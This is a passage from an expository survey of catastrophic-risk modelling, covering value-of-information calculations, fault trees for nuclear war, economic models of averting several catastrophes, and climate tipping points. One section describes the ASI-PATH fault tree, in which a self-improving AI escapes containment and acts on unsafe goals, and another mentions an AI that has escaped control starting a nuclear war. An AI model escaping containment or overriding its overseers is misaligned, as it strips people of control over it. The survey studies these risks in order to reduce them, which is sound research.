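Most research gives an imperfect answer. Suppose a study identifies the right multiplier 80 per cent of the time. If it reports 2, the nuclear action leaves an expected hazard of 9.6 per cent. If it reports 1, the AI action leaves 7.8 per cent. The average is 8.7 per cent, so the study lowers the expected hazard by 0.3 percentage points a decade, three-fifths of the reduction that perfect information would bring.

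A study has no value in this calculation if none of its possible results would change the planner's action. For a planner who starts 70 per cent confident that the multiplier is 2, the nuclear action is better by 9.4 to 9.8 per cent. Even if a study that is right 60 per cent of the time reports a multiplier of 1, the planner's confidence in 2 falls only to about 61 per cent, and the nuclear action is still better. The study would have to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to have any value.

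The links also affect the value of research. If the climate is damaged, the nuclear action leaves a hazard of 12 per cent with a multiplier of 2 and 9 per cent with a multiplier of 1. The AI action leaves 15 per cent and 9 per cent respectively. The nuclear action is never worse, so finding out the effect of AI on nuclear risk would not change the choice and is worth nothing. If the climate might be damaged, an analyst who ignores it will overestimate the value of research on that effect.

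Research may also take time or attention away from protection. If the planner had to give up a whole decade of action to learn the multiplier, the average hazard in that decade would be 12 per cent instead of 9. The later reductions in hazard, discounted by 0.75 a decade as before, add up to at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the three points added, so the planner should act without knowing. If a small team could do the research while the protective work continued, the research would be worthwhile.

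### Barrett's method, with asteroids and nuclear war

A standard value-of-information calculation for a real decision has to compare the cost of research with the value of preventing a catastrophe. Barrett notes that published estimates of that value range from $10 billion to infinity. His 2017 method avoids the problem by asking how much a funder could spend on research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as the best option offered beforehand. The answer is the expected value of

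w = c_before × (risk reduction after research / risk reduction before research) − c_after,

where each c is the cost of the option that looks best at that point. For example, suppose that the best option costs $10 billion and cuts the annual probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If research would identify another $10 billion option that cuts it by 1.5 in a million, the research is worth up to $5 billion.

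Barrett applies this to three dangers: asteroids that existing telescopes can track, dark comets they may miss, and nuclear war. He considers two ways to reduce them. Tracking and redirecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion over thirty years and helps only against visible objects. Storing a year's food for seven billion people costs $1.8 trillion, at about $0.70 per person per day, and helps against all three. Because nobody knows how well either would work, he assumes that each reduces the risks it affects by 10 to 90 per cent. For nuclear war, he uses an annual probability between zero and one in a thousand, with one in ten thousand as the most likely value. He then draws 10,000 random combinations of the inputs.

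If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking them reduces about twenty times as much risk per dollar as food storage and has a 99.9 per cent chance of being the better buy. When Barrett adds nuclear war, food storage reduces about two and a half times as much risk per dollar as tracking and has an 80 per cent chance of being better. The value of perfect information rises from $400 million to $2 billion. The ranking reverses, even though Barrett treats the dangers as independent, because the same food would help after an impact or a war.

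Barrett presents the inputs as illustrative, and the result also depends on how he compares the options. He sets no budget limit, although the food costs 240 times as much as the tracking and a funder with $10 billion could not buy the winning option. His probabilities do not change over time, so his model cannot address whether to act now or later. He also says research can have positive value under his formula even if the best option stays the same. The standard calculation gives such research no value, so his dollar figures are not directly comparable with standard ones.

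### A diagram of AI catastrophe

Barrett's diagram of these dangers includes decision nodes for asteroid redirection and food storage, but it represents each danger as a single event. A model that shows where governments could intervene needs more detail about how each catastrophe happens.

For AI, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, provide some of it in a diagram called ASI-PATH. They combine an influence diagram with a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to its causes. The causes meet at AND gates, where all of them must happen, or at OR gates, where one is enough. At the top is a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold:

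- such a rapid improvement is possible;
- people build an AI that can begin it;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

ASI-PATH has decision nodes as well as chance nodes. The five choices are to set up boards that review risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine AI systems, and use some AI systems to restrain others. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from a choice to each event it affects, because its effect may differ from one event to another. A review board might stop a large laboratory project but have little influence on an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. The choice to encourage safety research has thirty arrows, one for each combination of three broad approaches to safe goals, five ways each could fail, and whether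 the failure comes before or during the AI's rapid improvement.

Barrett and Baum label the gates in one part of the diagram "AND/OR?" because they do not know how the causes combine there. The type of gate can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that developers use four safety measures and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing. If any one of them is enough for safety, the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. If all four are necessary, it is about 94 per cent. Better estimates of how often each measure fails would not show whether one is enough or all four are necessary.

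ASI-PATH treats every event as true or false and assigns no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered them too uncertain. It also has no value node. It can therefore help a planner list the options and see where each would take effect, but it cannot rank them.

### A diagram of nuclear war

Baum and colleagues' nuclear war model is also a fault tree, with fourteen scenarios in two branches. In one branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. The threat may come from a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without war. Each of these can escalate intentionally or by accident, which gives six scenarios.

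In the other branch, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack and strikes back. Four scenarios begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a detonation by a group that built its own bomb, an accident at home, or an accident abroad. Four more begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a scientific rocket launch, human error, or a technical fault.

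The annual rate of nuclear war is the sum over the two branches:

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, and P_T is the chance that one does. λ_F and P_F are the rate of false beliefs about an attack and the chance that a state acts on one. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Baum and colleagues supply a list of 60 historical incidents as a starting point for estimates but do not calculate a probability.

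They observe that international tension tends to raise all four quantities in the equation. An analyst who multiplies long-run averages will miss this. In an invented example, half of all years are calm, with 0.1 false alarms a year and a 0.1 per cent chance that each leads to a strike. The other half are tense, with 0.3 alarms a year and a 0.9 per cent chance. Multiplying the averages gives a war rate of 0.1 per cent a year, but calculating the rate for each kind of year and then averaging gives 0.14 per cent. A chance node for tension, with arrows to all four quantities, would represent this dependence.

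Baum and colleagues discuss policies in the text, but the diagram of their nuclear model contains only events and has no decision nodes. One policy they mention, keeping nuclear forces ready to launch at short notice, may deter an attack but also makes an accidental launch more likely. A decision node for alert levels would therefore have arrows into both branches, and the best choice would depend on which effect is larger.

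### Joining the diagrams

The two diagrams could not be joined as they stand because their top events differ. The top event in the nuclear model is any nuclear attack by one state on another, while in ASI-PATH it is a major global catastrophe. The nuclear branch would need decision nodes and another chance node for the severity of the war, and the joint model would need a value node that covers both kinds of catastrophe. Neither diagram has a climate variable, so the modeller would have to add one.

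Time is harder to add. The nuclear model produces an annual rate, but ASI-PATH has no dates, even though Barrett and Baum think timing matters. If people build a self-improving AI early, slower hardware may make it easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to make it safe. A dynamic network could represent this trade-off with one node for accumulated safety knowledge and another for available computing power, each changing from one time step to the next.

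The links would then be arrows between parts of the two diagrams. AI in early-warning systems could change both the rate of technical faults and the chance that leaders believe a false alarm. International tension could make nuclear war more likely and weaken research review boards, which Barrett and Baum say might need a treaty to cover work in other countries. The modeller would also have to avoid counting any event twice. For example, a nuclear war started by an AI system that has escaped control could belong to either diagram.

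A joint model could use one set of nodes for survival and recovery after several different catastrophes. Convergence Analysis, a research group, published causal diagrams that run from risky research, other human actions or natural events through the first harm to the collapse of civilisation and existential catastrophe. The early stages differ from risk to risk, but the later ones are often similar, and so are the measures that help there, such as refuges. Convergence Analysis did not design the diagrams for slow catastrophes such as global warming, for interactions between risks or for numerical estimates, so all the probabilities for the shared nodes would still have to be estimated.

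### The state of the field in 2026

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams or other structures suit each kind of AI risk. The paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, so it leaves out most of what a joint model with climate change and nuclear war would need.

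They report that most current models are static and represent one attack against one set of defences. Adding copies of the nodes for different times is technically feasible, but it greatly increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty. The copies would also make it possible to represent feedback, which an ordinary Bayesian network cannot do because its arrows may not form a loop. If AI affects the risk of war and war affects AI development, a network with these copies, called a dynamic network, can have an arrow from AI in the 2030s to war in the 2030s and another from that war to AI in the 2040s.

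Most current models also treat their uncertain parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and the 54 probabilities for one action in the small three-variable network have 1,431.

Many workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worthwhile given the available data. Extra detail can make an estimate look more accurate even when the estimate depends on numbers that nobody can justify. Participants came close to agreeing that the field needs several models. If models with different structures rank the same policies in the same order, the ranking may be useful even when their risk estimates differ widely.

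Barrett proposed a way to decide where detail is worth adding to a model. The modeller starts with a broad, shallow model that covers as many risks and policies as possible, with only rough ranges for the numbers. Value-of-information calculations then identify which uncertainties could change the choice of policy, and the modeller adds detail there first. This would direct effort to the links that matter for a decision, provided that the first model includes them.

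## Results from theory: which catastrophes to avert, and how fast to advance

The more detail a model has, the harder it is to see which assumption produced its answer. Several economists have instead studied catastrophes with models simple enough to solve by algebra. Their proofs hold for every set of numbers that meets the assumptions, not just for one computed example, but the models leave out most of the links between nuclear war, climate change and AI. The economists address two main questions: which catastrophes a society should pay to prevent, and whether faster technological progress makes that society more or less likely to survive.

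### Two catastrophes and one pool of consumption

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that one catastrophe can change how much it is worth spending to prevent another, even if neither affects the other's probability. Both reduce consumption, and so does the cost of preventing them. The poorer a society is, the more welfare it loses when consumption falls by another unit.

How much more depends on risk aversion, η. The welfare from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1 − η), so with η = 2 it is −1/C. Halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 then lowers welfare by 1, and halving it again lowers welfare by 2.

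Martin and Pindyck's simplest case has two dates. Consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society prevents them. Each destroys half of consumption, so a quarter is left if both strike. With η = 2 and no discounting, total welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5 if society does nothing.

Society's willingness to pay to prevent a catastrophe is the largest fraction of its consumption it would give up at both dates. If it gives up w to prevent one catastrophe, its welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). This equals −5, its welfare if it prevents neither, when w is 0.40. If the other catastrophe did not exist, its willingness to pay would be 0.33. The second danger makes it more valuable to prevent the first, because a society that expects to be poor has more to lose from becoming poorer still. Preventing both is worth 0.60, less than the 0.80 obtained by adding the separate values,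 because a society that has already given up 40 per cent of its consumption finds any further sacrifice more painful.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 0.35. Preventing either one alone passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the benefit of 0.40 exceeds the cost. Welfare is −3/0.65 = −4.62 if society prevents one catastrophe and −2/0.65² = −4.73 if it prevents both. Both options are better than doing nothing, but preventing exactly one is best.

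It makes no difference which catastrophe is prevented, because the two are identical and unconnected. But if the first caused the second, as a climate disaster might lead to a war, preventing the first for 0.35 would prevent both and give a welfare of −3.08, while preventing only the second would still give −4.62.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

The full model has an endless future in which consumption grows at a steady rate g. Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, at a constant average rate λ per year, and each strike permanently reduces consumption to a random fraction z of what it was. The same type can strike repeatedly, and the types are independent. If society prevents nothing, its expected welfare is −1/[(η − 1)D], where

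D = ρ + (η − 1)g − Σ λᵢ(E[zᵢ^(1−η)] − 1)

and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future welfare. A larger D is better. Each type of catastrophe subtracts its own term from D, and preventing that type removes the term, whatever else society prevents. In this sense the benefits add.

Costs multiply, because each one is a permanent tax on the consumption that the others leave. Taxes of 20 and 10 per cent leave 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay w and the tax τ into units of welfare,

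B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1,

and prove that society should prevent the set of catastrophes with the largest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

A society that is already preventing some catastrophes should therefore add another only if its ratio B/K is greater than 1 plus the total B of the others. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3. Preventing the first catastrophe costs 20 per cent of consumption and is worth 60 per cent, while preventing the second costs 10 per cent and is worth 20 per cent. But once society has decided to prevent the first, the second would need a ratio above 6.25. Its ratio is only about 2.4, so society should not prevent it.

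Picking catastrophes one at a time, starting with the most serious, can also lead to the wrong set. In another example, η is 2. Preventing the largest catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing either of two smaller ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The largest is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. A planner who starts there will add one of the smaller ones, which raises the score to 1.39, and then stop, because adding the other would lower it to 1.37. Preventing only the two smaller ones gives the highest score, 1.41. In general, the planner has to compare every possible set, of which there are 128 for seven catastrophes and about a million for twenty.

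Martin and Pindyck also let society reduce the rate of a catastrophe without eliminating it. If the costs of successive reductions compound in the same way as the taxes, society should usually reduce at most one catastrophe partially, and either eliminate or ignore each of the others.

These results hold only if η is above 1. Other dangers leave less consumption for a given catastrophe to destroy, but they also make each unit of lost consumption matter more. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and society can judge each catastrophe separately by whether the benefit of preventing it exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck cite research in finance and macroeconomics that puts η between 2 and 5 or higher. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also work if both costs and benefits were changes in the growth rate of consumption rather than in its level.

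### Seven catastrophes with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes. In this table, "worth" is the willingness to pay to prevent one catastrophe, as a share of consumption, given the risk of the other six.

| Catastrophe | Average strikes per century | Average loss | Cost of prevention | Worth if η = 2 | Prevent? | Worth if η = 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
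| Very large epidemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Preventing any one of the catastrophes is worth more than it costs, but society should not prevent them all at either level of risk aversion. With η = 2, Martin and Pindyck's inputs imply that preventing a climate catastrophe would be worth only 3.3 per cent of consumption if it were the sole danger, which is less than the cost. The other six dangers raise this to 4.8 per cent, which is more than the cost. But preventing the five catastrophes marked "yes" in the table removes most of that background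 danger. Preventing a climate catastrophe is then worth about 3.4 per cent of the remaining consumption, so society should not pay for it.

With η = 4, rare but very large losses count for much more, so climate enters the best set of catastrophes to avert, while bioterrorism and storms drop out. Martin and Pindyck regard η as a choice for policymakers, so whether climate belongs in the set depends on the value they choose. They also call the inputs speculative and largely illustrative. For example, they assume that climate catastrophes occur at a constant rate, although they think a rising rate is more likely. Their list of catastrophes includes nuclear terrorism but not nuclear war or AI.

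Some of these catastrophes would kill people as well as reduce consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption using estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. By this measure, the death of 1 per cent of the population is as bad as losing 5 per cent of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2021) adds deaths to the theory and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10 per cent of annual consumption. The 2019 working paper of the same title reports that the risk of severe economic contractions accounts for part of this figure, and that the risk of pandemics also makes avoiding contractions more valuable.

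The 2015 formula cannot represent extinction as a loss of 100 per cent of consumption. With η above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so expected welfare is finite only if near-total losses are rare enough. In the model, people survive every catastrophe to rebuild and face the next one.

The formula can handle one policy that prevents two kinds of catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a measure against both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, which they treat as a single type of catastrophe with a mixture of losses. An analyst could also count a climate disaster that immediately starts a war as one larger catastrophe. But if climate damage permanently raised the yearly chance of war, as in the invented world with stable and damaged climates, the rates would no longer be constant and the formula would not apply.

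### State risk and transition risk

Work on the speed of technological progress usually starts from the opposite assumption, that a single catastrophe ends civilization. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two ways technology could cause such a catastrophe. State risk comes from technology that already exists, and it accumulates over time. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year they exist brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from developing new technology, for example by running an experiment nobody has tried before. It accumulates with each advance, however long the advance takes.

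An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that technology must pass through fifty dangerous levels before the world becomes permanently safe, and that it normally passes through one a year. With state risk, the hazard is 1 per cent for each year spent on these levels. With transition risk, it is 1 per cent for each level gained. These are the chances of never suffering a catastrophe:

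| Course of development | State risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 61% | 61% |
| Double speed | 78% | 61% |
| Stop for good halfway | 0% | 78% |

Doubling the speed of advance halves the time spent at each dangerous level, which reduces state risk but does not change transition risk. Stopping halfway avoids half of the transition risk, but under state risk it leaves the world with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

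### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk and no safety policy. If h(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level, the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA,

and the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X). A higher speed reduces the contribution of each level. If X is finite, acceleration therefore improves the chance of survival, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the original speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely.

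The second case leaves out how long the world lasts, which many people would care about. In the invented world with four live states, the hazard never falls below 12 per cent a decade once the climate is damaged and AI is advanced. That world therefore cannot survive forever, but its expected lifespan is longer if AI advances later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in cases like this.

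Their proof also assumes that everything relevant to the hazard speeds up together, so that vaccines, early-warning systems and safety methods arrive sooner by the same amount as the technologies that make them necessary. In a counterexample, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the world has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI without also speeding up improvements to the institutions that manage nuclear crises is closer to this counterexample than to the theorem.

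### A planner who buys more safety as the world grows richer

So far nothing guarantees that technology will ever become safe. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that writers who describe the present as a temporary "time of perils" mostly assert that it will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. In their second model, technology A sets the highest possible consumption, and a planner keeps a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly hazard is

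h = c × A^a × x^b, with a above 0 and b above both a and 1.

For a given x, better technology is always more dangerous. But because b exceeds a, the planner can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety.

The planner maximises expected welfare, discounting future welfare. When the world is poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner may spend nothing on safety while the hazard rises with technology. As the world grows richer, extra consumption matters less and the planner has more to lose, so safety spending begins. If η is above 1, the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with theories in which pollution rises and then falls as an economy grows.

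In this model, long-run survival is provably possible only if η is above 1. Welfare from consumption then has an upper limit, so a rich planner gains almost nothing from further consumption and keeps buying safety. With η below 1, further consumption remains so valuable that the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. At exactly 1, the hazard falls, but too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite. Martin and Pindyck's results also depend on η being above 1. However, their society does not become more willing to pay for safety as it grows richer, because each catastrophe takes the same fraction of consumption from rich and poor alike.

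In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the present hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes just one decade of a danger that lasts for centuries.

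In the simulation, society must make growing sacrifices to survive. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent a year and the fraction x falls by 1.2 per cent a year, or about 70 per cent each century. The sacrifice includes income forgone by banning dangerous but productive technologies, as well as direct spending on safety. Even so, a government would eventually have to give up almost everything its technology could produce. Slower growth would make the planner less willing to do this. At the simulation's values, if technology grew only in proportion to some power of time, that power would have to exceed 5 for the world to have any chance of lasting.

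The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety today, which strengthens the case for acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor government policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

The results for transition risk are less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without safety policy, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. A ζ above 1 would mean that developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn. If ζ is exactly 1, as in the invented fifty-level example, speed has no effect on cumulative risk.

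Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises from 1 to 1 + b/(η − 1), or 3 if both b and η are 2. Faster progress makes the planner spend more on safety, and in this model the same spending covers every experiment under way at the time. That is plausible for monitoring waste water for new diseases, which can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy.

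Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may well be high. Both the original and revised versions use a single measure of technology and a single total hazard. A technology that makes nuclear war more or less likely raises or lowers the total, but the planner cannot tell which danger has changed or choose to develop one technology before another.

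### Moving computing power into safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a planner some of that choice within AI development. A regulator decides how one laboratory divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The monthly hazard of permanently losing control of AI combines both kinds of risk:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

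F is the level of capability and S, as before, is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is state risk, and the second is transition risk, which the paper calls step risk.

Slower progress means more months at each dangerous level, which adds state risk and leaves the total step risk unchanged. But it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each level arrives, and that knowledge grows at half its normal rate even when no computing power is set aside for safety. At the allocation the paper examines most closely, moving a unit of computing power into safety research reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more if it comes from capability research than from customers. Slowing down helps here because part of the protection depends on time rather than on the level of technology, which is also why acceleration hurts in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

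The best source of the computing power also depends on what customers lose. Slowing capability research delays better models and may also delay the day when that research ends and its computers can serve customers. If customers will then be able to use all of that computing power, taking computing power from them during development reduces the hazard with less loss to them. Capability research should contribute as well if customers will be able to use none of it. The break-even point is where customers get 63.5 per cent of computing power after development ends.

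In the baseline, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator can take up to 11.5 per cent of the value of customer services over that period. Doing more of the safety work early, when the knowledge gained can protect against more of the later danger, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. If the initial chance is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

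The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper bases its rate of safety learning on a judgement from the same example, that stricter safety requirements would cut the figure to 40 per cent. It interprets those requirements as a twelve-month pause at the start, so the model partly assumes the benefit of extra time. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does, and it includes no nuclear or climate hazard. Including nuclear war would strengthen the case for delay if finished AI made war more likely, and weaken it if finished AI made war less likely.

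### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should go towards making it safer. The risk arises once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending during the period lowers the chance of extinction, and those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives. The best share of income, s, satisfies

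s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 per cent increase in spending. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average annual consumption. With an effectiveness of only 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 per cent of income.

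The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3 per cent. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent, the best share averages more than 8 per cent. Spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile in most cases, though not if the risk is very low and spending does little to reduce it.

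These figures give no weight to future generations. The conclusion follows from the high value that people place on their own lives, so it does not depend on a particular view about the long-term future. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP while responding to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. The weak point is that the ranges for how far spending can reduce the risk, and at what cost, are assumptions.

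Jones suggests including other existential risks through the discount factor, as Cook and Corlouer do. In his baseline, an independent 10 per cent chance that something else kills everyone during the decade would lower the best share to spend on AI safety from 15.8 to about 14.7 per cent. In Martin and Pindyck's model, by contrast, other dangers make prevention more valuable, because their catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer rather than killing everyone. Nuclear war could do either, so whether it raises or lowers the best level of AI safety spending depends on how many people would survive it.

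As in Cook and Corlouer's model, a fixed discount factor cannot represent a link between risks. If safer AI reduced the chance of nuclear war, the 15.8 per cent figure would be too low.

### How much risk a planner would accept

A planner may also be able to refuse to develop a dangerous technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a planner would tolerate in exchange for much faster economic growth. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions in society. In the best scenario, its goals match human interests and people become extremely rich. In others, humanity goes extinct, immediately or after a delay.

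Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. They say this result fails only if the welfare from consumption has no upper limit. The gains from extreme wealth can then outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

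For the welfare function that Martin and Pindyck use, the dividing line is again η = 1. Suppose people now consume four times the level at which life is barely worth living, and death has a welfare of 0. With η = 2, welfare is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of that minimum level, so welfare is 0.75 today and can never exceed 1. A planner would accept at most a 25 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. If people already consumed ten times the minimum level, the planner would accept at most 10 per cent, because there would be less left to gain.

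With η = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. The planner who starts at four times the minimum would accept even a 90 per cent chance of extinction if humanity, should it survive, could consume about a million times the minimum. Jones's earlier model, from 2024, has another exception. If AI also reduces mortality, fairly large risks can be worth taking, because additional years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

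Growiec and Prettner concentrate on AI takeover and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which they say would make the total risk higher. The planner's tolerance for AI risk also depends on dangers other than takeover. In the example with η = 2 and a starting level of four, suppose that refusing AI leaves a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war kills everyone, and that AI would remove this danger. The planner would then accept up to a 32.5 per cent chance of extinction from AI, because refusing is no longer safe. If instead the 10 per cent chance of such a war arises only with AI, the limit falls to about 17 per cent.

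## Results from computed models: climate tipping points and the fate of civilisation

When catastrophes change one another's hazards, take decades to do their damage and leave a planner time to respond, algebra is impractical and modellers have to solve the Bellman equation by computer. Climate economists have taken this approach furthest, because they already had a standard model of the world economy and a list of abrupt climate changes that could trigger one another. Models of civilisation as a whole cover more dangers, but most only simulate what might happen and leave out the choice of policy.

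### Five tipping points in one decision problem

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a different state, causing damage that people cannot undo. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, put five of them into one decision model. They started from DICE, economist William Nordhaus's model in which a planner divides the world's output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. The planner in DICE knows exactly how the climate will behave, but in their version, DSICE, each tipping event may or may not begin in any given year.

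| Tipping event | Chance by 2200 on a path to 3°C | Yearly hazard per degree above 1°C | Years until full damage | Final loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Ocean circulation collapses | 22% | 0.063% | 50 | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 52% | 0.188% | 1,500 | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | 34% | 0.104% | 500 | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 48% | 0.163% | 50 | 5% |
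| El Niño becomes more persistent | 19% | 0.053% | 50 | 10% |

The chances in the second column come from a survey of climate scientists that Kriegler and colleagues published in 2009, and the hazards in the third column reproduce those chances. Each hazard is zero until the planet is 1°C warmer than before industrialisation, then rises in proportion to further warming. At 3°C, the hazard of melting in Greenland is 2 × 0.188, or about 0.38 per cent a year.

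Each event can also change the hazards of the others. The hazard per degree becomes

B = b × (1 + the sum of f over all the events that have already begun),

where b is the figure in the table and f is the effect of an earlier event on this one. An f of 0.5 raises the hazard by half, and a negative f lowers it. The effects need not be the same in both directions. Melting in Greenland makes an Atlantic collapse more likely, but an Atlantic collapse makes melting in Greenland less likely.

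The same formula could represent links between nuclear, climate and AI risks, but it adds the effects, whereas the invented example with four live states multiplies them. In that example, multipliers of 1.5 and 2 raise the nuclear hazard from 4 to 12 per cent a decade. The additive formula would treat them as f = 0.5 and f = 1, giving 4 × (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 10 per cent. To choose between the formulas, a modeller would need evidence about what happens when both conditions hold at once.

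Once an event begins, its damage grows steadily to a final level and stays there. If all five events reach that level, the world loses 38 per cent of GDP. Cai and colleagues call the damages the most problematic part of the model, because so few estimates exist. Earlier work with DICE associated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation with a loss of 25 to 30 per cent. Cai and colleagues chose 15 per cent for this event because the higher figure, combined with the other four events, could have made the total excessive.

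The state has sixteen variables. Six come from DICE: the capital stock, three stores of carbon and two temperatures. Each tipping event adds two more, one for whether it has begun and one for how far its damage has progressed. Without the second variable, the model would lose the Markov property, because an Atlantic collapse that began last year has a different future from one that is nearly complete.

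### How to solve a problem of that size

A table with a value for every state would be far too large. With only ten levels for each of the eleven continuous variables and two for each of the five yes-or-no variables, it would have 3.2 trillion entries for every year. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017) avoid this with DSICE, a program that approximates the value of all the states in a year with a formula and repeats the Bellman calculation for each year over centuries. This requires solving millions, sometimes billions, of small optimisation problems. Their own nine-variable study used a few million processor-hours on a supercomputer and covered hundreds of combinations of assumptions.

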